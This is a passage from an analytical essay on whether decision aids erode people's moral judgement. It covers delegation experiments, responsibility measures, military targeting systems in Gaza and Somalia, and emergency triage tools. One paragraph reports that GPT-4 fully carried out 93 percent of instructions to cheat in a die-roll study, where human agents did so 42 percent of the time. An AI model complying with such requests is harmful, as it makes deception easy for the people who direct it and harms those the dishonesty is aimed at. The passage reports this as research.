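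But binding may not be a good measure of the sense of agency when people work with machines. In *Intentional binding reflects pair dynamics and sense of agency*, binding matched the sense of agency when two people acted together but not when a person acted with a computer. That experiment involved coordinated movement rather than supervision, so it doesn't directly contradict Berberian and colleagues, who found that binding was related to what participants said about their agency. Feeling that one's button press turned a plane is also quite different from feeling answerable for a decision to take a child from home.

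An AI can also influence people who feel that a decision is entirely theirs, so an operator's confidence that she made a decision herself is little guarantee that she made it independently. In the conformity experiment by Venerina and colleagues, participants whose AI gave reasons saw it as a guide to the correct answer, but did not feel that they had given up control. One described making the decision "entirely on my own". *Don't blame me* also cites a 2025 experiment by Salatino and colleagues as evidence that an AI's behaviour heavily influences people in morally challenging situations.

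### Cheating through a machine

Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025), in *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, tested whether delegation changes what people do as well as how they feel. In the first of their 13 experiments, 597 participants each saw the results of ten die rolls and earned one cent for each point reported, so they could make more by lying. One group reported the rolls themselves. The others delegated the reporting to a machine, and the researchers varied how they instructed it. In a second experiment, with 801 participants, people could choose whether to delegate. About half did, and the results were almost the same:

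| How participants reported the rolls | Honest participants |
| --- | --- |
| In person | about 95% |
| By telling the machine which number to report for each roll | about 75% |
| By choosing one of three sets of examples to train the machine | about 50% |
| By setting a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | about 15% |

Köbis and colleagues explain this by the moral discomfort of seeing oneself as dishonest. Someone who turns a dial towards profit benefits from lying without having to spell out a lie. The researchers did not expect honesty to fall among people who had to write explicit rules, but it did, which suggests that delegation makes cheating easier even when the instructions are unambiguous.

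The 15 percent figure probably understates how many people meant to be honest. The dial had seven settings, and apparently only one counted as honest, so participants who turned it at random would have looked dishonest 86 percent of the time. But *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behavior*, a Max Planck Institute for Human Development summary of the research, reports that between a third and a half of the dishonest participants cheated as much as possible, compared with about one in six if they had chosen at random. The main results also held when the researchers compared the reported numbers instead of sorting people into honest and dishonest.

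This is the best evidence that behaviour can get worse without any loss of moral skill. The researchers assigned people to groups at random, so the groups should have started with similar standards, and setting a dial takes too little time for anyone to lose a moral skill. Rahwan (2025), in *AI assistants encourage dishonesty*, adds that many participants afterwards wanted to go back to doing the task themselves.

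The vagueness of the instructions may matter more than whether they go to a machine. In a third study, 390 people wrote instructions in ordinary language for both a human and an AI. About a quarter asked for some cheating, and there was no clear sign that they asked the AI for more. But GPT-4 fully carried out 93 percent of the requests to cheat, while human agents fully carried out 42 percent, even though they would have earned a bonus for complying. An organisation that replaces a junior colleague with software may therefore lose someone who would have refused such requests.

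Unlike these participants, most operators receive a recommendation instead of giving an instruction, and they rarely profit from a bad decision. The participants are more like the managers who decide what an aid should predict or how many people it should flag. A manager can save money by raising the score at which the aid flags a family, without ever having to name the families who will go without a visit.

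Another experiment, *Strategic delegation of moral decisions to AI*, let people choose whether to involve an AI when dividing money with someone else. Those who involved the AI gave away less, but because they chose to involve it, it is hard to know whether it caused their selfishness. People who usually care about others were more likely to involve the AI than people who don't. This fits moral disengagement well, because people who feel no guilt about being selfish have no need to distance themselves from the decision.

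### Feeling, control and blame

How responsible an operator feels, how much control she has over the outcome and how much others blame her may not match. MIT Sloan Management Review's *How AI Skews Our Sense of Responsibility* similarly distinguishes being held accountable, for example by a criminal court, from the sense of responsibility that makes someone think ahead about how her actions may affect others. Moral disengagement concerns this sense of responsibility.

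Douer and Meyer (2019), in *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making*, proposed a way to calculate how much a person contributes to a decision made with an aid:

responsibility = *H*(*X* | *Y*) / *H*(*X*)

Here *X* is the person's decision and *Y* is the aid's output. *H*(*X*) is the uncertainty about the decision, measured in bits, and *H*(*X* | *Y*) is the uncertainty that remains once the aid's output is known. The result is 1 if the decisions are independent of the aid and 0 if the aid determines them. Suppose an aid flags half of all cases and a social worker follows it 95 percent of the time, whether or not it flags the case. *H*(*X*) is then 1 bit, and *H*(*X* | *Y*) is −0.95 log₂ 0.95 − 0.05 log₂ 0.05, or about 0.29 bits, so her share of the responsibility is 29 percent. If she followed it 99 percent of the time, her share would be 8 percent.

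The formula, like an agreement rate, doesn't measure whether she used her judgement. A social worker who studied every file and independently reached the aid's answer in 95 percent of cases would also score 29 percent.

In two laboratory experiments, Douer and Meyer found that the formula's predictions correlated strongly with both how much people contributed and how much they thought they had contributed. The main exception was people who were bad at the task and had a much better system to help them. They relied on it too little and took on more responsibility than they should have. People who feel less responsible may therefore often be right that they have less influence. *Rethinking personhood and agency* describes a more worrying case, in which someone who could have questioned a recommendation excuses the harm by saying that "the system decided".

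Other people don't seem to treat following an AI's advice as a particularly good excuse. In *Does AI and Human Advice Mitigate Punishment for Selfish Behavior?* (2025), people judged decision-makers who had followed selfish advice. They assigned slightly more responsibility to the adviser if it was a human (an average score of 37.8) than if it was an AI (35.7), but the difference is tiny compared with the spread of the answers. They punished decision-makers no less for following a human than for following an AI.

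Sometimes the operator gets far more blame than her control justifies. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) compares her to the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the driver. In a moral crumple zone, the nearest human takes the blame, which protects the technology's reputation.

Elish's main example is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A valve stuck open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct gauge for some crucial water levels, and the operators shut off the emergency pumps because they thought there was too much water. Managers had also ignored earlier trouble with clogged filters. Elish accepts that the operators made mistakes, but early headlines blamed the accident mainly on human error. Similarly, when a self-driving Uber killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018, the local police chief soon suggested that Uber was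 probably not at fault and that the safety driver might face charges. Investigators later reported that the software had failed to recognise the pedestrian and that the car's own automatic braking had been disabled.

Operators don't get the blame after every accident. When the Therac-25 radiation machine gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s, newspapers blamed the computer. Elish points out that investigators had months to find the fault before the story became public, and that the technicians had almost no way to know anything was wrong. She chose her cases to illustrate an idea, so they can't show how common moral crumple zones are.

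Deskilling can make the unfairness worse, because operators may be blamed for lacking a skill they lost through automation. In 2009, an Air France plane crashed into the Atlantic, killing all 228 people on board. Elish notes that lack of practice at manual flying may have been a major reason why the pilots failed to correct a stall.

### How to tell disengagement from lost skill

If operators have only disengaged, their judgement should recover as soon as they feel responsible again. A 2000 experiment by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, which Cummings describes, gives some support for this. Participants in simulated flights who had to justify their strategies and results missed fewer problems, followed fewer wrong recommendations and performed better overall. Automation bias therefore seems to depend partly on effort. But the task was technical, and the experiment was not designed to test whether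 people recover after years of relying on an aid.

A better test would compare social workers who have used a score for years with colleagues who never have. Both groups would judge new cases with the score on the screen, because removing it might make the decision feel more like their own. For half of the cases, each worker would know that she must personally explain her decision to the family and could not use the score as a defence.

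Hypothetically, workers new to the score might notice seven out of ten important points in a file, and eight when they must explain themselves. If experienced users go from five to eight, they had disengaged, but if they only reach six, they have probably lost some skill. The comparison group is essential because almost anyone tries harder when they have to explain themselves, and the extra effort could hide some of the loss of skill.

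A quick recovery would be strong evidence against lost skill, but a slow one would be harder to interpret. Bandura describes how people disengage gradually, through repetition. A prison guard who strapped down the legs of condemned men at 126 executions said he used to think about it afterwards at home, but eventually "it was just another job". Telling such a man that he is responsible might not change much, even if he could still explain what is troubling about an execution.

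If Vallor is right that moral skill depends on practice, operators who no longer regard the decisions as their own may also lose skill, because they get little practice. Restoring their sense of responsibility might then work well after a year with the aid but poorly after ten.

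## What do the cases from military targeting show?

Targeting officers are the operators Vallor worried about most, and their mistakes can kill whole families. The public evidence about them is unusually poor, because armies keep their procedures secret and outsiders rely on anonymous soldiers, press releases and death counts. It shows that decision aids have helped armies find targets much faster, and several soldiers say that they or their colleagues barely checked the results. But none of it shows that using an aid changed how anyone reasons about killing.

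### How a target is chosen and approved

Dorsey (2025), in *Proportionality under Pressure*, describes a targeting cycle with six phases, which staff don't always follow in order:

1. Commanders set the aims of the campaign.
2. Analysts find possible targets, verify them and rank them.
3. Planners compare weapons and estimate what each would do.
4. Commanders assign aircraft or other forces to the target.
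5. Crews carry out the strike and check that it is still lawful.
6. Staff assess the results.

Decision aids help mainly with finding targets, choosing weapons and carrying out strikes. For example, an aid may estimate how likely a man is to belong to an armed group, or how many people are in his building.

Before approving a strike, a commander has to establish that the target is lawful and take every feasible precaution to spare civilians, such as waiting until a man leaves his family's house or using a smaller bomb. The proportionality rule covers the harm that remains. It forbids an attack if the expected civilian deaths, injuries and damage would be excessive compared with the "concrete and direct military advantage" the attacker expects. There is no formula for comparing the two. The legal test is what a reasonable commander would have decided with the information available beforehand.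 Lawfulness therefore doesn't depend on whether the strike turns out to kill an unexpected crowd or nobody at all.

An estimate of civilian deaths helps with the factual part of this judgement, but it can't show whether four deaths would be excessive in a strike to kill a mechanic who repairs rocket launchers. Green and Chen's distinction between estimating a risk and deciding what to do about it applies here. Moral deskilling would mainly affect the decision, including whether the commander thinks of waiting.

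### From body counts to casualty limits

The American military tried to manage wars with numbers long before it had machine learning. In Vietnam, Defense Secretary Robert McNamara relied heavily on statistics, and the military treated the number of enemy dead as a measure of progress. *Crimes of Dispassion* (Renic and Schwarz, 2023) quotes an army medic, Wayne Smith, who said the body count led to "a real incentivizing of death". Soldiers who had to report kills had a reason to count any dead villager as an enemy.

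In later wars, the US used casualty limits called non-combatant casualty cut-off values. If planners expected a strike to kill more civilians than the limit, a more senior officer had to approve it. The limit was sometimes zero and reportedly as high as 30. It was never meant to define how many deaths were proportionate. With a limit of 30, a strike expected to kill 29 civilians needed no senior approval, but 29 deaths could still be excessive if the target was a single foot soldier. Busy staff may see that the estimate is under the limit and treat the moral question as settled. The Pentagon had dropped these limits from its doctrine by 2018.

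Dorsey argues that casualty limits and AI systems belong to the same trend, in which armies translate legal and ethical judgements into thresholds and statistical models. AI makes the problem worse by adding speed, scale and an appearance of precision. A commander may come to treat proportionality as a calculation that the system has already done, and her own ability to judge may decline. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) similarly warns that protection for civilians could gradually weaken if states let probabilistic outputs replace legal assessment.

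The history makes this worry credible, but casualty estimates and limits can also restrain commanders. A limit of zero means that nobody can knowingly kill a civilian without asking a superior, and a commander who gets no estimate may assume that a house is empty. The effect depends on how high the limit is and what happens when a strike exceeds it. There is very little direct evidence that commanders who use such numbers become worse at judging proportionality. Critics of targeting aids sometimes cite the Polish colonoscopy study instead, but that study is weak evidence even for deskilling in medicine.

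### Does systematic killing erode moral agency?

Renic and Schwarz make a broader argument against autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without human intervention. They say that some of the worst killing in history was calm and well organised, and that autonomous weapons would make such killing easier. They are replying to defenders of these weapons, who often point out that frightened or vengeful soldiers commit atrocities.

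Renic and Schwarz draw on the psychologist Herbert Kelman, who asked in 1973 what weakens people's ordinary inhibitions against violence. One cause is authorisation, when a superior approves the violence and people stop consulting their own morals. Another is routinisation, which splits the killing into small tasks so that people rarely have to make a decision. The third is dehumanisation, which makes people stop seeing the victims as deserving moral concern. It also damages the killers, who no longer act on their own values. Renic and Schwarz think AI strengthens all three, because operators defer to a calculation they can't follow, perform a narrow task within seconds, and see the target as a pattern in data.

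The most relevant case is the American drone programme, in which people made the decisions. Officials first justified the strikes as a way to kill confirmed, top-level terrorists, but the journalist Ryan Devereaux concluded that the US ended up killing "a never-ending stream of nobodies". Barack Obama later said that the machinery "started becoming too easy" and that he had to impose reforms. An intelligence source said that analysts called the person they were following a "selector" and stopped using his name.

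The drone programme is good evidence that standards can slip when killing becomes routine. It is weaker evidence about AI, because humans made every decision. Renic and Schwarz also chose their examples from the worst episodes of systematic violence, so they can't show how often a well-organised army loses its restraint. Kelman's account, like Bandura's, explains how people with intact moral standards stop applying them, which is different from losing the ability to judge.

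The first argument on the other side is that people make mistakes. Renic and Schwarz cite the analyst Larry Lewis, who found that human misidentification caused close to half of the civilian casualties that US forces inflicted in Afghanistan. If an aid prevented half of those mistakes and changed nothing else, civilian casualties would fall by about a quarter. Dorsey accepts that aids can sometimes help to protect civilians. The ethicist Deane Baker adds that even with an autonomous weapon, people still decide whether to use it, so they can comply with the laws of war.

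This seems right for a single strike. But if an aid cuts the harm per strike by a quarter and the army carries out twice as many strikes, total harm rises by half. Anyone defending targeting aids therefore needs to say what commanders will do with the time they save. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, which outlines how targeting works, says that technology can limit civilian deaths or expand them, depending on how an army uses it at certain critical points.

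### The Israeli systems in Gaza

Human Rights Watch (2024) assessed four digital tools that the Israeli military used in Gaza. One monitors evacuations by tracking mobile phones. Another, called the Gospel, lists buildings and other structures to attack. Lavender, the best known, reportedly scores how likely a person is to belong to a militant group. The fourth, Where's Daddy?, reportedly alerts the military when a target enters his family's home.

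The Israeli military announced in November 2023 that the Gospel had helped it bomb 12,000 targets, according to a Washington Post investigation carried by the NZ Herald. Aviv Kohavi, a former chief of staff, said that analysts used to produce 50 new targets a year in Gaza and that the machine generated 100 a day.

Most of what outsiders know about Lavender comes from soldiers. Abraham (2024) reported the accounts of six Israeli intelligence officers. They said that in the first weeks of the war the system marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants, and that officers could adopt its lists without examining the intelligence behind them. One officer reported normally spending about 20 seconds on each target, just to make sure it was a man. The officers said the system was known to make errors in about 10 percent of cases. On a list of 37,000, that would be 3,700 people, though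 it isn't clear how the army counted errors or how many people on the list it attacked. Fortune (2024) noted that none of the sources was named and that it could not verify their accounts.

The Post interviewed more than a dozen people and heard a similar but less uniform story. Before the war, a prediction from Lavender needed support from two pieces of intelligence gathered by people, but the requirement fell to one at the start of the war. Vetting a target took between three minutes and five hours, but some poorly trained soldiers attacked people without any corroboration. "In the beginning of the war, they cut the work in half," said one person, who thought this acceptable in wartime. He said the problem was that they sometimes then cut all of it.

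The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) denies much of this. It told the Guardian that it does not use AI to identify terrorist operatives or to predict whether someone is one. It described the system as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of people approved for attack. Analysts must examine each target independently, and commanders must assess the expected harm and advantage of each strike. The IDF told the Post that, if anything, its tools had reduced harm to civilians.

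Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless* (2024) finds the two accounts partly compatible. A directive can demand an independent examination that tired or hurried officers skip. The accounts do conflict over whether the software predicts who is a militant. Several witnesses say they saw it do this, while the army, which has an obvious interest in the answer, flatly denies it. The witnesses seem more credible, but nobody outside the army can be sure without the software or its records.

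### A green light for a building

The Post also described another program, which is more useful for understanding proportionality because it shows how an estimate of civilian harm reached a commander. A soldier said that his unit was told to estimate casualties for a campaign against about 50 buildings in northern Gaza. Analysts used the number of phones connecting to a nearby tower as the number of people in the district, then divided it by the district's usual population. If a building's occupancy was estimated at 25 percent or less, the system showed a green light, and the case could go to a commander for a decision.

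A building that normally housed 40 people could therefore get a green light with ten people inside. The formula also missed small children and anyone whose phone was off or out of power. If it applied a district's average to every building, it would miss a house where several displaced families had gathered. The soldier was stunned by how crude the formula was. He thought that without the software, the army might have phoned residents to check whether they were home, which would have been slower but more accurate. In June 2025, +972 Magazine reported that the army was still declaring neighbourhoods "green" with an algorithm it knew to be inaccurate.

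This is close to what Dorsey fears, because a colour leaves out the facts that a judgement of proportionality depends on. A commander who sees only green doesn't know whether to expect nobody or ten people, or whether any of them might be children. But nobody has reported how the commanders in this case reasoned, and some may have asked how many people the green light stood for.

The acceptable number of civilian deaths also changed. Tal Mimran, a former legal adviser to the Israeli military, told the Post that in 2014 the limit was one civilian for a high-level terrorist. Breaking the Silence, an Israeli organisation that collects soldiers' testimony, put the limit in the recent war at about 15 for a low-ranking Hamas member and far more for senior ones. The military says its assessments follow the law and aren't made by category. If the testimony is right, commanders chose to accept many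 more deaths, and an officer who approved a strike within the new limit may have been following a terrible rule while her own sense of proportion stayed the same.

Software may still have made the rule more harmful. A limit of 15 deaths for a low-ranking fighter does much less harm if analysts can find only 50 targets a year. Some of the Post's sources argued that automation made the change possible by producing long lists of minor militants. Hovd's point about scale applies, since each approval might look defensible to the officer who gives it even though the total is appalling.

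### What the soldiers said about themselves

In the Guardian's report on the six Israeli officers, reposted by Ednews, one officer said that everyone there had lost people on 7 October 2023. "The machine did it coldly," he said. "And that made it easier." Another said he had "zero added-value as a human, apart from being a stamp of approval".

The second officer said he spent 20 seconds on each target and checked dozens a day. At that speed, 60 targets take 20 minutes. Unless his other duties filled the rest of the day, he could have spent much longer on each one, so lack of time probably doesn't explain the brief checks. It seems more likely that his superiors asked for nothing more, or that he thought a longer look would make no difference. Either would be disengagement rather than lost skill. He could also see that his approval added nothing, which takes some judgement.

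Common Dreams reports that another source, called B., said that officers "did checks" at first and that verifying a target took "just a few seconds". If the checks shrank within weeks, that seems too little time for a skill to decay, but enough for a habit to form.

The intelligence veterans interviewed for *Kill Lists*, in the London Review of Books, put more of the blame on their commanders. David (not his real name) volunteered for a surveillance unit that was not meant to choose targets, but after the war began, the unit started drawing up target lists for the air force. "They wanted to show success, so they lowered their standards," he said. Another veteran, Alon, said that commanders wanted to bomb hundreds of targets a day and that letting the machines do it was the simplest way. David said some of his colleagues were shocked by the number of civilian deaths but would "compartmentalise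 their moral feelings", while others didn't care.

The clearest loss of skill in these accounts was at an organisation, Israel's signals intelligence service, Unit 8200. In the years before the war, it cut Arabic specialists and removed several leaders it considered resistant to AI, according to people who spoke to the Post. By October 2023, 60 percent of its staff worked in engineering and technology, twice the share of a decade earlier. An internal audit found that some of its language software misinterpreted important Arabic slang. Hamas members, for example, used *batikh*, or watermelon, as a code word for a bomb. Working out which meaning a speaker intends is technical work, but an innocent person's life may depend on it.

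Reports to senior commanders also didn't show whether a finding came from an analyst or an algorithm, and two former senior leaders said that junior analysts found it harder to bring warnings to the top. A commander could therefore judge proportionality badly because nobody tells her what she needs to know. These accounts may be biased, since people who lost an internal argument about AI have a motive to blame it for what went wrong.

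### Project Maven in Somalia

Project Maven is a Pentagon programme that uses AI to detect people, vehicles and other objects in footage from drones and other sensors. In Shabibi (2026), in *Maven's dawn*, an analysis for the monitoring group Airwars, its arrival at an American base in Somalia dates from December 2017. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven AI Rollout in Somalia Was Followed by a Threefold Rise* (2026) summarises the Airwars figures, from which one can calculate the deaths per strike:

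| | Two years before Maven | Two years after |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Civilians killed (minimum) | 25 | 79 |
| Civilians killed per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| Strikes with reported civilian deaths or injuries | about 1 in 7 | more than 1 in 5 |

If deaths per strike had stayed the same, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians. Roughly 35 of the 54 additional deaths therefore reflect the higher number of strikes, and 19 reflect more deaths per strike. A few especially deadly strikes could account for those 19.

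Both changes have a good alternative explanation. In March 2017, President Trump designated parts of Somalia as "areas of active hostilities", which removed rules requiring near certainty that a strike would not harm civilians (The Intercept, 2020). The administration also let officers lower in the chain of command approve strikes, and the military made more use of private contractors. According to the Mail & Guardian, Amnesty International counted 14 strikes in 2016, at least 35 in 2017 and at least 47 in 2018, so the sharpest rise came mostly before Maven arrived.

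Maven may still have contributed, since it was meant to find more targets and speed up attacks. Shabibi accepts that other factors played a part, and says that the Pentagon's secrecy about which strikes used AI makes firm conclusions nearly impossible. Shabibi also finds no evidence that the technology reduced harm, which counts against its supporters' promises. But Maven could still have prevented some deaths while looser rules made the campaign deadlier. Palantir, which supplies the military with the Maven Smart System, told Airwars and The Intercept that its technology is critical to protecting civilians in war.

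An incident in Syria shows more clearly how such software can affect a decision. During the 2019 raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, Maven detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. A man named Barakat lost his right arm, and two of his friends died. He said they were farm workers on their way home. The US military rejected his claim of harm and never released the results of a second review.

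Without Maven, the commander might never have noticed the vehicle, so the software may have affected the decision by directing his attention to it. But detecting a vehicle is different from judging who is inside. Nobody has published what the commander believed about the passengers or how much time he had to find out. He may have weighed the risk to civilians as he always had but been wrong about the facts.

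The Pentagon's secrecy also makes it hard to say what part AI played in the US strikes on Iran in 2026, or in the case of the school in Minab. In the same year, the deputy defence secretary told Pentagon leaders that the Maven Smart System would become a permanent programme across the military. Maven's wide use makes it plausible that AI helped select some targets in Iran, but it isn't evidence that AI selected a particular building. An old map or a wrong coordinate can put a school on a target list without any AI. To attribute such a strike to AI, investigators would need records of where the target came from, what the software showed and what the people who approved the target checked.

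### Simulated decisions to kill

Experiments avoid the secrecy around military targeting but are less realistic. In an early one, published in 2024, Holbrook and colleagues showed people brief images and asked them to decide whether they had seen enemies or civilians, and whether to kill. A robot then agreed or disagreed at random. When it disagreed, participants were less confident and reversed their decision in most cases, and their accuracy fell substantially.

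This result is worrying evidence of automation bias, because people gave up judgements that were often right to follow worthless advice. It is little evidence about moral skill, because the task was to identify people from a glimpse, and someone who trusts the robot's identification over her own can care just as much about civilians. The participants also weren't trained targeting officers, who might be harder to sway, or easier after months with a fairly accurate system.

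The 2025 experiment by Salatino and colleagues comes closer to testing judgments of proportionality. Military cadets played drone operators who had to decide whether to attack, given the presence of enemies and the risk of harm to civilians. They made some decisions alone, some with an AI that tended to favour attacking and some with one that tended to favour restraint. The AI's advice influenced their decisions in the morally difficult cases. The cadets said they felt less responsible when working with either AI, but an indirect measure of their sense of agency did not show the same decline.

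The cadets had to weigh a military gain against a risk to civilians, so the advice may have changed how much weight they gave each. Or they may have assumed that the AI had information they lacked, in which case the advice changed only their beliefs about the situation. The influence could also be good, since a cautious system could make officers more careful. Neither experiment tested whether people judged differently once they were working alone again.

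### Moral injury among drone crews

Many drone crew members are troubled despite their distance from the victims, which suggests that distance does not end moral engagement. *Conscientious Centaurs* (Alexander, 2025) cites a study by Otto and Webber that found no significant difference in mental-health diagnoses between pilots of drones and manned aircraft. Other studies have found more psychiatric symptoms among drone crews. A former wing commander at the Nevada base that runs many of the flights said that the war wasn't really 8,000 miles away but "18 inches away", on the screen.

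Alexander is interested in moral injury, the damage to someone's conscience from doing, witnessing or failing to prevent something that violates their own moral beliefs. Its signs include shame, guilt and a loss of trust. Diagnoses of post-traumatic stress and depression among drone pilots are only indirect evidence of moral injury, because post-traumatic stress is a different condition, based more on fear, and the depression might come from exhausting shifts. Still, the diagnoses make it hard to argue that killing through a screen feels like a video game.

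Alexander predicts that soldiers will feel responsible even when an autonomous weapon chooses the target. He calls this "moral enmeshment" and supports it by analogy. Bomb-disposal teams in Iraq and Afghanistan named their robots and sometimes held something like a funeral for one that was destroyed. A company commander feels responsible for what his Marines do when he isn't there. In an example from the philosopher Bernard Williams, a lorry driver who kills a child through no fault of his own still feels a regret that a bystander wouldn't feel. Someone whose weapon unlawfully kills a family might feel the same regret.

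Alexander presents this as a theory, and some of the analogies are better than others. People who mourn a robot are attached to a teammate, but they may still be indifferent to the people a robot kills. The lorry driver is a better parallel, but he knows that he has killed a child. A drone pilot may watch a man with his children before the strike and see the bodies afterwards, while an officer who approves a name from a list in 20 seconds may never learn who else was in the house. Moral engagement probably depends more on what people see of their victims than on their distance from them. If so, the evidence from drone crews offers limited reassurance about decision aids.

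The Israeli reservists are better evidence. David and 41 others signed an open letter explaining why they would no longer serve in the war. The letter argued for a deal to free the hostages and did not mention the number of civilians killed, but David called the mass bombings "depraved". Working with targeting lists had evidently not destroyed his ability to recognise a moral wrong. But soldiers who agree to talk to journalists are likely to be more troubled than their colleagues, so his case shows only that moral judgement can survive such work.

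Guilt also often comes too late to help anyone. An officer may approve a strike on a house without hesitating and later lie awake over it. Her distress shows that she still has moral standards, but not that she applied them when she approved the strike, which is when they could have protected the people inside.

### Changed judgement or changed orders?

An officer whose superiors demand hundreds of targets a day, require less evidence and accept more civilian deaths will approve more harmful strikes even if her moral judgement is as good as ever. The soldiers' accounts of Gaza fit this description. In Somalia, looser rules and approval by lower-ranking officers could have had a similar effect. Testimony from Gaza also suggests that some officers felt less responsible, but it comes from a few people who had just been through a massacre and a mobilisation. Grief and anger could have changed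 their priorities without any software. Nobody has compared these officers with others who fought in the same war without the aids, or tested how either group judges cases unaided.

The explanations imply different remedies. If orders and permissive rules caused most of the harm, a new commander could undo much of it within days by restoring the two-source requirement, lowering the casualty limit and telling officers to take their time. If months of approving names have weakened the officers' judgement, they would spend longer on each review under the same orders but still overlook a family living next door to the target.

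## What do the cases from clinical triage show?

Most published studies of hospital decision aids measure speed, accuracy or money. Hospitals still publish far more about their aids than armies do, so triage should be a better place to look for moral deskilling. The most revealing evidence about clinicians' moral judgement comes from an American insurance business, where staff objected to an algorithm and their managers overruled them.

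### What triage tools predict

Triage means sorting patients when staff can't treat everyone at once. In an emergency department, a nurse has three to five minutes to put together a patient's complaint, vital signs and medical history, according to *Perceptions and attitudes of emergency department nurses toward artificial intelligence applications*. Nearly everyone is eventually treated, so her decision mainly affects how long each person waits. On a battlefield or in a pandemic, there may be too few surgeons or ventilators, and patients given the lowest priority may go untreated.

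*AI-Based Triage Decision Support* (Levin, Steinhart and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that three American emergency departments have used. It estimates three risks for each patient: dying in hospital or needing intensive care, needing emergency surgery, and being admitted to hospital. If either of the first two risks passes a threshold, the tool recommends level 1 or 2, the most urgent. Otherwise, the chance of admission determines whether it recommends level 3, 4 or 5. The nurse sees the recommendation with a short explanation and can choose a different level.

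Pain counts in this scheme only if it helps to predict one of the three outcomes. A kidney stone is agonising but rarely puts anyone in intensive care, so the tool could easily recommend a low priority for a patient with one. Under the Emergency Severity Index, a five-level scale commonly used without software, nurses can put a patient in level 2 because of severe pain or distress. A nurse who keeps doing this against the tool's advice is giving weight to pain and distress that the tool's objective leaves out.

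Protocols for extreme scarcity usually rank patients by their expected survival. *Smart Medical Evacuation Support System for the Military* describes software that does something similar. It calculates a wounded soldier's chance of survival from sensor readings and uses the result to help set the soldier's triage colour, which guides the decision on whom to evacuate.

### Two patients and one bed

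"Expected survival" can mean different things. Suppose that two patients need the last intensive-care bed:

| | Chance of survival without the bed | Chance of survival with the bed | Gain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Patient A | 60% | 80% | 20 points |
| Patient B | 10% | 50% | 40 points |

A hospital gives the bed to A if it ranks patients by their chance of survival with treatment, and to B if it ranks them by how much treatment improves that chance. Over 100 such choices, always treating A would leave 90 survivors on average (80 patients like A and 10 like B), while always treating B would leave 110.

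Ranking by danger would also favour B, who will probably die without the bed. But the patient in more danger is not always the one who would benefit more. If treatment raised B's chance of survival only from 10 to 20 percent, A would gain more from the bed even though B would still be in more danger.

How long each patient needs the bed can reverse the answer again. Suppose A needs it for two days and B for ten. In those ten days the hospital could treat five patients like A and save one extra life on average, compared with 0.4 from treating B.

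None of these rankings records that A is in severe pain, that B would be left with a disability she dreads, or that B's chances are poor partly because she couldn't afford a doctor last year. A hospital could add some of this to the formula, but somebody would have to choose the weights, and the additions can cause new problems. For instance, a formula that deducts points for disability will tend to rank people who are already disabled lower.

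There is still a good case for using a formula, because a tired nurse may treat two similar patients differently or favour the one who reminds her of her father. In *Who should decide how limited healthcare resources are prioritized?*, participants described algorithms as free of bias more often than human staff. They were partly right, since a formula applies the same rule to everyone, though the rule itself may be unfair.

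Researchers could also use this pair of patients to test for a shift toward the objective. If nurses who had worked for years with a list ranked by survival chose A more often than nurses who never had, even with all the probabilities stated, that might still not be a moral change. The nurses who used the list could have stopped asking what happens to A without the bed, which is a mistake even for someone who cares only about saving lives. Varying the pain and the disability while keeping the probabilities fixed would help distinguish these explanations.

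### Who moves up and who moves down

Levin and colleagues compared about 170,000 emergency visits in the 180 days before and after each of the three departments introduced its tool, between 2021 and 2023. Nurses assigned many more patients to the two least urgent levels afterwards:

| Urgency | Before | After |
| --- | --- | --- |
| High (levels 1 and 2) | 27.3% | 24.9% |
| Middle (level 3) | 48.8% | 39.7% |
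| Low (levels 4 and 5) | 23.9% | 35.4% |

The high-urgency row follows from the other two. The departments saw about 22,700 high-urgency patients in each period, so the share of these patients fell only because the departments saw more patients overall.

Moving down isn't necessarily bad for a patient, because hospitals often send people with minor problems to a fast-track area, while those in the middle tend to wait longest. The median stay fell from 311 to 292 minutes, and Levin and colleagues attribute about 16 of those 19 minutes to the tool. But a median for all patients can't show whether people in severe pain waited longer than before. Some of the researchers also work for the tool's maker. In addition, a before-and-after comparison during the COVID-19 pandemic can easily pick up the effects of other changes.

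The study is mainly about money. The departments handled 9.6 percent more visits, and their operating margin rose by an estimated $12.6 million by the hospital's own cost accounting. These gains give managers a strong reason to want nurses to follow the tool, though there is no sign in the study that anyone pressed them to.

It is hard to find out how often nurses override such tools, and for which patients. *An Integrative Review of Automation Integration in Emergency Nursing Practice* reports that AI recommendations matched the assessments of expert nurses in 76 to 92 percent of cases. In a department with 200 patients a day, the AI and expert nurses would disagree about 16 to 48 of them. But the figures don't show what a nurse does after seeing the recommendation. *Psychological safety and perceived risk are associated with emergency nurses’ intention* reports a mid-2025 survey of nurses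 in nine Shanghai emergency departments that have adopted the same triage system. Every nurse surveyed had used the system for at least three months, but the paper is about whether they wanted to use it rather than how often they overrode it.

Software seems to be slightly better than triage nurses at prediction. Nover and colleagues asked nurses to predict which patients would be admitted and compared their answers with a model's. According to a summary by epocrates, a medical reference service, the nurses were right 81.6 percent of the time and the model 85.4 percent, and combining their predictions did no better than using the model alone. If nurses have an advantage, it is more likely to be in noticing things that admission doesn't measure, such as fear, pain or having nobody at home.

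Hospitals could check whether nurses keep acting on things like pain, which many already score at triage. If nurses gave patients with the same vital signs and the same severe pain less urgent levels after a tool was introduced, and still did so on days when it was switched off, that would be fairly good evidence of a lasting change in priorities. None of these studies reports such a comparison.

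### Giving the machine the medic's values

An aid's fixed objective might pull operators away from their own values. One answer is to build the operator's values into the aid. *In the Moment*, a programme run by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, investigates whether people are more willing to hand over decisions to an AI that shares their priorities. It focuses on decisions that experts disagree about.

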